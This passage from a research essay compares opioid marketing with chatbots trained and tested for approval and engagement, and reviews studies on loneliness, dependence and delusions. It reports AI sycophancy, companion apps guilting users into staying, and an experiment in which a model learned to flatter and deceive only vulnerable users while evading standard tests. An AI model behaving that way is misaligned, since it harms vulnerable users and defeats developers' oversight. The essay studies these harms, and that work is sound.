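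This weakens the claim that the 2010 switch pushed people directly into heroin. It does less to weaken the claim that Purdue's early marketing caused deaths, because the data begin ten years after OxyContin's launch. Alpert and colleagues found that prescriptions for other oxycodone products also grew faster in the states without triplicate programmes, although there had been no difference before 1996. They think Purdue's campaign made doctors more comfortable with strong opioids of every brand. If so, Purdue's marketing was partly responsible for the generic pills people were misusing in 2009, and OxyContin's small market share by then understates the company's influence.

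According to both accounts, the safer pill did not reduce overdose deaths. By 2010, many people were already addicted and could get other pills or heroin. The change might have done much more good in 1996, when fewer people depended on the drug.

### Patients who lost their prescriptions

Oxycodone sales fell after 2010 as state and federal authorities acted against overprescribing. This created a new danger for patients who had taken opioids for years.

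In April 2019 the FDA warned doctors against suddenly stopping opioids or quickly reducing the dose in patients who were physically dependent, after receiving reports of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide. It required new label instructions advising doctors to lower doses gradually and plan the reduction with each patient. Such reports do not show how often abrupt cuts do harm, and some of the patients may already have been in serious trouble. But the danger is a predictable result of making so many people dependent.

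These patients also complicate the estimates of marketing's effect. Someone who started OxyContin in 1999, lost the prescription in 2012 and died from heroin a year later would count towards the effect of the 1996 launch in the triplicate study. The launch was one cause of that death, and the way the prescription ended may have been another.

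## How chatbot training and testing can reward harmful use

Premise 4 is that AI companies share the opioid makers' incentive and have a means of acting on it. The means is easier to test than the incentive, because researchers can train a model themselves and see what it learns. The incentive varies with how a company makes its money.

### Approval in place of benefit

A chatbot company can't easily tell whether an answer helped someone. It can tell whether the person liked it, from a thumbs-up, a paid rater's score or a visit the next day. Preference training therefore moves the model towards this rule:

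y*(c) = the answer y with the highest E[A(u, y) | c]

- c is everything the model has to go on, meaning the conversation so far and any stored facts about the user.
- A(u, y) is how much user u would approve of answer y.
- E[… | c] is the average over all the users who might have produced c.

The rule does not include the benefit to the user. This is harmless when people most approve of the answer that is best for them, as someone asking for a recipe usually will. But a person who has just decided to stop taking their medication may most approve of an answer that congratulates them. The rule also picks a separate answer for each c. If the conversation shows that a user rewards bad advice, the highest-scoring answer is bad advice, and users who would object to it never see it.

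Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far such training moves a model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In the ideal case:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

The reward is the reward model's score, β is how strongly the company trains on that score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects it, and that agreeing always scores one point more. With β = 1, agreement rises to about 40 percent, and with β = 2 to about 65 percent. A model that started at 1 percent would reach only about 3 percent with β = 1, so the same training produces much less agreement in a model that rarely agreed at the start.

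Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the highest-scoring of several answers was chosen, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on what the raters rewarded.

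Raters seem to reward flattery less than many researchers had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of the difference came from cases where the user was right.

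The result was less reassuring for Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, as they do with the thumbs-up button. When a user there made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favour of the agreeable answer was 23.4 points. The gap was slightly negative in a collection that recruited raters from five countries to study differences in values. The collections differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more, partly because they may share the misconception.

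### A model that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to single out the users who reward bad advice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, they trained the model towards the answers users liked and away from the others.

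The experiments covered four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. In the second, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but hit an error that the user couldn't see, and users reacted badly when told about it. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, they wanted the chatbot to agree with their political views.

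Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and lying about failed bookings, which is not very surprising, since the researchers had designed the users to reward such answers. In the more important experiment, they made only 2 percent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and encouraged only them, while giving the rest sensible advice.

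Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, and the trained model scored about the same as it had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

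Williams and colleagues used simulated users and small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so their experiment can't show how many real people reward bad advice or how a current chatbot would behave. It does show that a model can learn to target vulnerable users without being told to. Purdue's managers told sales representatives which doctors to visit, but the model learned to treat vulnerable users differently because doing so raised its score.

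Volume bonuses also gave opioid sales representatives a reason to pursue harmful sales that nobody had ordered. But a representative could see the queue outside a clinic and report it. Training a model on approval produces no such report, and a lawyer searching the company's emails might find only a decision to use thumbs-up data. When the researchers had their model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always wrote that the harmful advice was for the user's own good.

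### Flattery and difficult goodbyes

Researchers have tested smaller parts of the mechanism in studies with real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

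In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Participants with the sycophantic version rated its answers 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants praised the objectivity of both versions about equally often.

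The study's design probably exaggerates how much people prefer flattering chatbots. The researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants talked to either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have been just as popular as the flattering one. Participants also only predicted whether they would use the chatbot again, so the results don't show whether they actually would.

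Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, can try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) simulated 200 short chats on each of six popular apps, each ending with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to prolong the chat. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this.

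The researchers then tried five of these tactics on 1,161 people who had just talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
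| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The most effective tactic did not make people want to quit, so a company that relied on cancellations to reveal a problem would get no warning. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the replies to the other messages. People did not stay longer because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 chats that continued, about three-quarters of people said again that they were leaving.

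An extra minute or so of chat hardly counts as an injury. De Freitas and colleagues also could not tell why the apps behaved this way. A character could be clingy because the model was trained for engagement, because the company instructed it to be, or because the model was imitating romantic fiction. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

### Engagement as a training target

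In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta researchers Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They write that these models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics", so there is no need to infer the company's goal from the chatbot's behaviour.

The developers could not train the model directly on engagement, because they could measure how much a person used the app only after the model had answered. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Other models learned from real conversations to predict how a user would react. Two of these predictions, whether the user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, helped the developers select answers for training.

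Meta then gave each new version to a random group of users for a week. It measured the breadth of engagement, which is roughly how many days people used the characters, and the depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch in July 2024 did better than the one before. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

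Version 12 was the exception. Depth fell by 2.9 percent and the new model overused emojis, even though the reward model had scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high rate. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on an imperfect prediction, and they now aim to keep that rate below 65 percent.

Meta noticed the problem because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by making some users dependent would have passed the same test. The company also ran safety checks and tracked other problems, including needless refusals and a preachy tone, but its published metrics do not measure whether users were better off. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent over the 15 versions, which may mean that the chatbot became more polite or that it told users fewer unwelcome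 truths.

*GCAgent* (2026), an account of chatbots built for online group chats, shows how usage figures can also influence what a company builds. Of the more than one million chatbots on the system, 97 percent were for companionship or casual conversation. A quarter of their users came back the next day, compared with 9 percent for two practical chatbots. Minors made up 65 percent of weekly users. A company that invested in whatever brought users back would build more companions, although the difference in return rates may arise because people need practical help less often.

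### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta set out to raise engagement, whereas OpenAI's failure with GPT-4o began with an attempt to make better use of feedback. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

By then the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It trained each one on several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added the thumbs-up signal and also changed the model's memory and how current its information was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

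The company also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research suggests there is one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Before the launch, the automated tests of the model's behaviour and the A/B test had both looked good. None of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, so only the expert testers' unease counted against the update. OpenAI later called its decision to go ahead "the wrong call".

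The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behavior was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

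Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the winning version, which staff called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees said this team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

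OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. This matters for premise 2 because a company that heard a vague complaint knew less than one whose staff had named the fault. The Slack messages might show which of these OpenAI was.

Going back to an earlier version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored an update from late March to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the late March update was one of them.

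The episode partly confirms the mechanism with real users. Training on an approval signal helped produce a model that flattered people, and the results of an approval test then favored releasing it. But the flattery was so crude that users mocked it in public, and OpenAI acted within days. A subtler version might have passed unnoticed, like the "one more thing" message that kept people talking without making them want to quit.

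### Growth targets after the safer model

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, though some staff still wondered why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT researchers had published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

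Safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged that some users had been badly affected, and ChatGPT now suggests breaks.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he said the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by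 5 percent before the end of the year. The same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now choose its personality.

This is the closest parallel so far to what happened at Purdue after 2010. In both cases a company made its product safer, and its managers then worried about demand and looked for ways to win it back. But Purdue had studied its lost sales and linked much of the decline to abuse, and nobody has published a similar analysis for GPT-5. Some people who missed GPT-4o may have depended on it in an unhealthy way, while others may simply have liked a warmer tone. A target for daily users is also not evidence that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to meet it.

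The pressure for growth is easier to document. Palazzolo and Drew reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that ChatGPT had reached a record 910 million weekly users, short of the 1 billion OpenAI's leaders had hoped for by the end of 2025. In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for new users and revenue. The newsletter Media, Ads + Commerce, which quotes that report, says OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power that year and needed very rapid growth to justify it.

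### What a heavy user is worth

Purdue earned money on every additional pill. A chatbot company's position is more complicated, and a rough formula helps to compare business models:

profit from one user = s × T + (a + f − k) × H

Here s is the monthly subscription fee, T the number of months the user pays it, and H the total hours of use. For each hour, a is the advertising revenue, f is any usage fee, and k is the cost of computing power.

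With a flat subscription and no advertising, a and f are zero, so every additional hour loses money. Suppose the fee is $20 a month and computing costs 10 cents an hour (both figures are invented). Someone who chats for 10 hours a month brings in $19 after costs, and someone who chats for 100 hours brings in $10. The light user is more profitable each month, but if they cancel after four months and the heavy user stays for a year, the totals are $76 and $120. A flat fee therefore gives the company a reason to discourage long hours, but still rewards it for any habit, healthy or not, that keeps people from cancelling.

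Usage fees are the nearest equivalent to selling pills. When De Freitas and colleagues did their study, every companion app they tested except Flourish sold premium extras, and PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried advertising. When Replika began charging for erotic messages some years earlier, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. A company with this kind of revenue can earn more directly from dependence than OpenAI can from a ChatGPT subscriber who talks all night.

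Additional use also brings in advertising revenue, but some hours bring in more than others. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes ads as valuable when people are close to a decision, such as what to buy. Someone who spends hours talking about their loneliness is rarely about to buy anything. OpenAI's rules also keep ads out of conversations that show loneliness or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, so those conversations earn no advertising revenue if the company applies the rules well. The same user may still see ads in other conversations, such as one about holidays.

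Investors create an incentive that the formula leaves out. A free user who sees no ads costs OpenAI money but adds to the daily and weekly user totals that the company presents as evidence of growth. These totals count people rather than hours, so they depend on whether users come back, and a ten-hour session adds no more than a ten-minute one.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Its actions partly support the stated aim. It withdrew an update that had done well in tests, made its next main model less flattering and added reminders to take breaks, all of which could have reduced use. But HH was the version that brought people back each day, and the target in October 2025 was for daily users. A company can truthfully say that it doesn't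 try to maximise time spent while still training and testing its models for return visits.

Whether that is harmless depends on why people return. *SAGE* (2026) defends the practice for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The company tries different standing instructions on real users and judges them mainly by how many people come back the next day. It does not use a standard depression questionnaire for this because many users would not fill one in. It rejects versions that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. Users who engaged more with Ash had also shown more improvement in depression, and a chatbot can't help people who leave after one conversation.

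That argument is reasonable but incomplete. The sycophancy test is a safeguard that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. But engagement and recovery may be linked partly because people who feel helped keep using the app, so instructions chosen to bring more people back will not necessarily help them more. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also wanted to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise.

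## When heavy use of a chatbot is harmful use

A company that trains and tests its chatbot for return visits profits from harmful use only if returning leaves some users worse off. No one can tell from usage logs alone whether it does. Doctors who treat pain have long faced the same difficulty, because a patient who takes large amounts of an opioid may be doing well. The distinctions these doctors draw are a good place to start.

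### Dependence without addiction

Heavy use is use far above the usual amount. Reliance means a person counts on the product and would lose something without it. Neither implies harm, as when a person with diabetes relies on insulin, for example.

Dependence on an opioid is a change in the body. After weeks or months of regular doses, stopping suddenly causes withdrawal. Many patients also develop tolerance and need a larger dose for the same effect. *Optimizing Opioid Use in Pain Management* defines addiction as compulsive use that continues despite harm, with craving and a loss of control. Nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes dependent, but *Drug dependence is not addiction—and it matters* estimates that about 8 percent or less of long-term pain patients become addicted. For this reason, as *Management of chronic pain with chronic opioid therapy* explains, psychiatrists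 using the DSM-5 diagnostic manual do not count tolerance or withdrawal as signs of addiction in a patient who takes opioids under medical supervision.

Addiction always involves harmful use, because harm is part of its definition, but dependence need not. Someone who takes one strong tablet at a party and stops breathing has been harmed without being a heavy user, dependent or addicted.

Chatbot users have no bodily withdrawal for researchers to observe, so researchers have to ask them how they feel. A common questionnaire for emotional dependence covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. People who miss a good friend would also score highly on the same questions about that friend, so a high score indicates how hard it would be to stop, not whether stopping would help. Another questionnaire, for problematic use, covers compulsive use with bad consequences,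 which is closer to addiction.

The terms come apart in four hard cases:

| Case | Heavy use | Reliance | Dependence | Addiction | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable pain patient on a high opioid dose | Yes | Yes | Yes, bodily | No | Only if another treatment would leave the patient better off |
| A lonely person who talks to a companion app for hours and feels better | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, emotional | No sign of it | Depends on what the hours replace |
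| A programmer who works with an AI agent all day | Yes | Yes | No | No | No sign of it |
| A user whose delusion a chatbot confirms in one short conversation | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In interviews for *My life is under control with these medications*, people with chronic pain were grateful for the relief opioids gave them but disliked the stigma and being dependent on the drugs. Both reactions can be justified, and the dose does not show whether the treatment is worth it.

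Harmful use is hardest to judge when the user is lonely. Feeling better is a real benefit, and someone who would otherwise spend the evening in silence may well gain from the app. But it may leave a person who would otherwise have called a sister worse off, even if both users have identical usage records and feel equally cheerful when they log off.

A company that looked for harm by counting hours of use would flag the programmer first and miss the deluded user. Break reminders would not help that user either, because the conversation would end before the first one appeared.

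### What happened when researchers assigned people chatbots

OpenAI and MIT ran the trial that some OpenAI staff considered too small and not rigorous enough. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for 28 days and told them to chat for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes.

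In the month-long trial, people who chatted with ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels of both. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted. Someone going through a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier for other reasons. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped or hurt people overall.

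The result from the randomised part of the trial was less worrying. People given the engaging voice talked longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet they were less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting. That comparison is imperfect because the voice itself influenced how long people chatted. Still, it does not support the idea that the version people use most must be the most harmful.

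*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test of how a chatbot's manner affects people. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to strengthen or weaken relationship-seeking, which includes expressing emotion, sharing supposed experiences and showing an interest in the user. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

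In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who had talked to a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship at the end of the month. The researchers describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research.

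This pattern appeared in 23 percent of participants. About one more person showed it for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed personal and emotional topics, one more person showed it for every 11.

People can want something more and like it less without being harmed. The warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing after a month. They lifted people's mood right after a chat, but this benefit faded too. Most people probably lost only some time, about five to ten minutes a day.

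Increasing the warmth also worked differently from increasing an opioid dose. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. This doesn't protect users from engagement-driven design, since a company tuning for engagement would settle on the moderate version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from neutral to that level of warmth. They also note that ratings from single conversations, which preference training usually relies on, capture warmth when it is most appealing.

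### Trials that found benefits, and trials that found nothing

Short conversations with a chatbot often make people feel better. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot were happier immediately afterwards than people who journaled about the same topics. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and a six-week study in which a wellness app improved students' wellbeing.

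Other trials found no lasting gain. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships with family and friends. A Canadian trial assigned 296 new university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal each day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a student became less lonely after two weeks. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts their improvement at around 9 percent. The chatbot did no better or worse than the journal.

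The largest benefit came from an app that people soon stopped using. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial of 1,964 Mexican women with psychological distress. A random half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy with exercises and a mood diary. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, within the range for ordinary psychotherapy. Women with access were also 35 percent more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, so the app does not seem to have replaced human care. The women reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app, which may have inflated the result.

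In the first week, 82 percent of the women with access used Mindsurf. After six months fewer than 10 percent did, and total use averaged about four hours. The women who improved most were not the heaviest users. When the researchers extended access from three months to six for a randomly chosen half of the users, use rose by 39 percent but mental health did not improve further. The women had apparently learned habits, such as better sleep routines, that they could keep up on their own.

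This counts against Slingshot AI's argument that return visits to its chatbot Ash are a good measure of benefit. By that measure, Mindsurf looks like a product that most of its customers abandoned. Angelucci and colleagues point out that a company selling subscriptions would capture only part of the value of an app that works this quickly. It would earn more from one that people kept needing.

### Lonely people seek out chatbots

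Outside trials, people choose how much to use a chatbot. If heavy users are lonelier, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more. A divorce or a move to a new city could also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Following the same people over time helps separate these explanations, but not completely.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect through in-person time was small, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use. The researchers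 measured chatbot use, in-person time and wellbeing in the same survey, so people who were already withdrawing from their friends could have turned to chatbots afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied difference-in-differences to Reddit posts to compare 3,451 users of the companion app Replika with similar people who did not use it. The study measured changes in language from the year before users first posted in a Replika forum to the year after. Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Their posts also focused more on other people, and some users said in interviews that the app had given them emotional support and social confidence.

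The two groups were probably not following parallel trends. People may start using a companion app just as their lives begin to get worse, and their earlier posts would not show that this was about to happen.

Studies of the general population are more reassuring. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used survey data to imitate a trial of frequent AI use among American adults. Frequent users later scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than similar people who used AI less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error makes an average increase of more than about 0.6 points unlikely. But frequent use meant several times a week for any purpose, so it included many people who used AI for tasks such as drafting emails. Also, only 16 percent of the original participants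 returned for the follow-up.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no cases, but ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users would include 91,000.

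### Delusions and self-harm in case reports

Evidence about rare and severe harm comes mainly from individual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose behaviour had become increasingly disturbed over a week. In excerpts from his chats, the chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode itself to drugs.

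In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever and had not been sleeping at all. A physical illness might therefore have contributed, and doctors investigated this extensively.

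A chat log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote and when. If a user's delusion appears in the log before the chatbot endorses it, the chatbot did not invent the delusion, though it may have strengthened it or delayed treatment. A log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Many people who develop psychosis would therefore have been using a chatbot even if it played no part.

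Counting cases doesn't give a rate either. JCOTS cites more than 50 psychological crises that The New York Times documented within a year, but nobody knows how many went unreported. Collections of published cases also need careful reading, because *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* counts an expert commentary and a review article among its cases, although neither describes a particular patient. Treating these reports as proof that chatbot psychosis is common would be the same kind of mistake as citing Porter and Jick's letter to show that addiction was rare.

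The reports make one mechanism plausible. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerability and intensive use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. This would fit the experiment in which a model learned to encourage only the users who rewarded bad advice. The mechanism remains a hypothesis, and *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses the term "AI psychosis" only as a description, without claiming that chatbots cause the condition.

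Evidence on suicide and self-harm is even harder to interpret. Much of it comes from journalism and lawsuits, and in lawsuits the families' account of the cause is an allegation. A person in despair may confide in a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning, so a conversation about suicide shortly before a death is not in itself evidence that the chatbot contributed. The chatbot's replies matter much more, for instance whether it discouraged the person from telling anyone.

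### Sudden changes as natural experiments

Researchers could study chatbots with a comparison like the one in the triplicate study, where people did not choose their own exposure. A company may release a feature in one country months before another, or withdraw a model overnight. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chат a day, then bar them from these chats by 25 November, as Fortune (2025) reported. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over it, although teenagers might move to another app, as people who misused OxyContin found other pills after 2010.

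Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) have already studied changes of this kind in *Disrupted Companionship*. They catalogued 30 times a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. For 19 of these, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before the change forward and measures how far later posts depart from it. To account for wider shifts in mood, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

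After a typical change, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10.1 percent and of stress by 5.8 percent. The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5 percent, though the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no increase. The increase in suicidal language was much larger when users lost something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations.

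Some of this may reflect who was posting, since users upset by a change have more reason to post than contented ones. The researchers also included most changes only if users had visibly objected to them, which made the researchers more likely to find a strong reaction.

Even a perfect version of this study would measure the effect of losing a chatbot, not the effect of having used one. Patients who depend on opioids suffer if a doctor abruptly stops the drugs, whether or not the treatment did them good. The distress that Do and colleagues found is evidence of emotional dependence and a good reason to withdraw models gradually, but it does not show that users would have been better off never using them.

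### A design for 2027

State laws could provide a more direct test because they change how chatbots behave without taking them away. Companion chatbot laws are in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more states' laws take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Oregon's and Washington's laws are the most useful for this test because they go beyond California's by covering engagement optimisation (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

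Researchers could survey teenagers aged 13 to 17 who already use companion chatbots, in Oregon and Washington and in states with no such law. They could also survey users aged 18 to 20 in all these states, whom the stricter rules for minors do not cover. The first survey would have to take place before the laws start, and the second a year later. The main outcome could be loneliness, on the four-point scale that Fang and colleagues used:

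effect = (ΔTₗ − ΔAₗ) − (ΔTₙ − ΔAₙ)

- ΔT is the average change in teenagers' loneliness over the year.
- ΔA is the same change among users aged 18 to 20.
- l marks the states with the new laws and n the states without one.

Subtracting the older group removes the effect of anything that touched all young users in Oregon and Washington, such as a local recession, and subtracting the other states does the same for anything that affected teenagers everywhere, such as a popular new app. If engagement-driven design makes teenagers lonelier and the laws restrain it, the result should be negative.

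The main threat is that companies may change their chatbots in every state, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. Teenagers in the comparison states would then get the same protection, and the estimate would be close to zero even if the laws had done a lot of good. The researchers should also record how the chatbots behave in each state and how long teenagers use them. Alpert and colleagues similarly confirmed that less OxyContin had reached the triplicate states.

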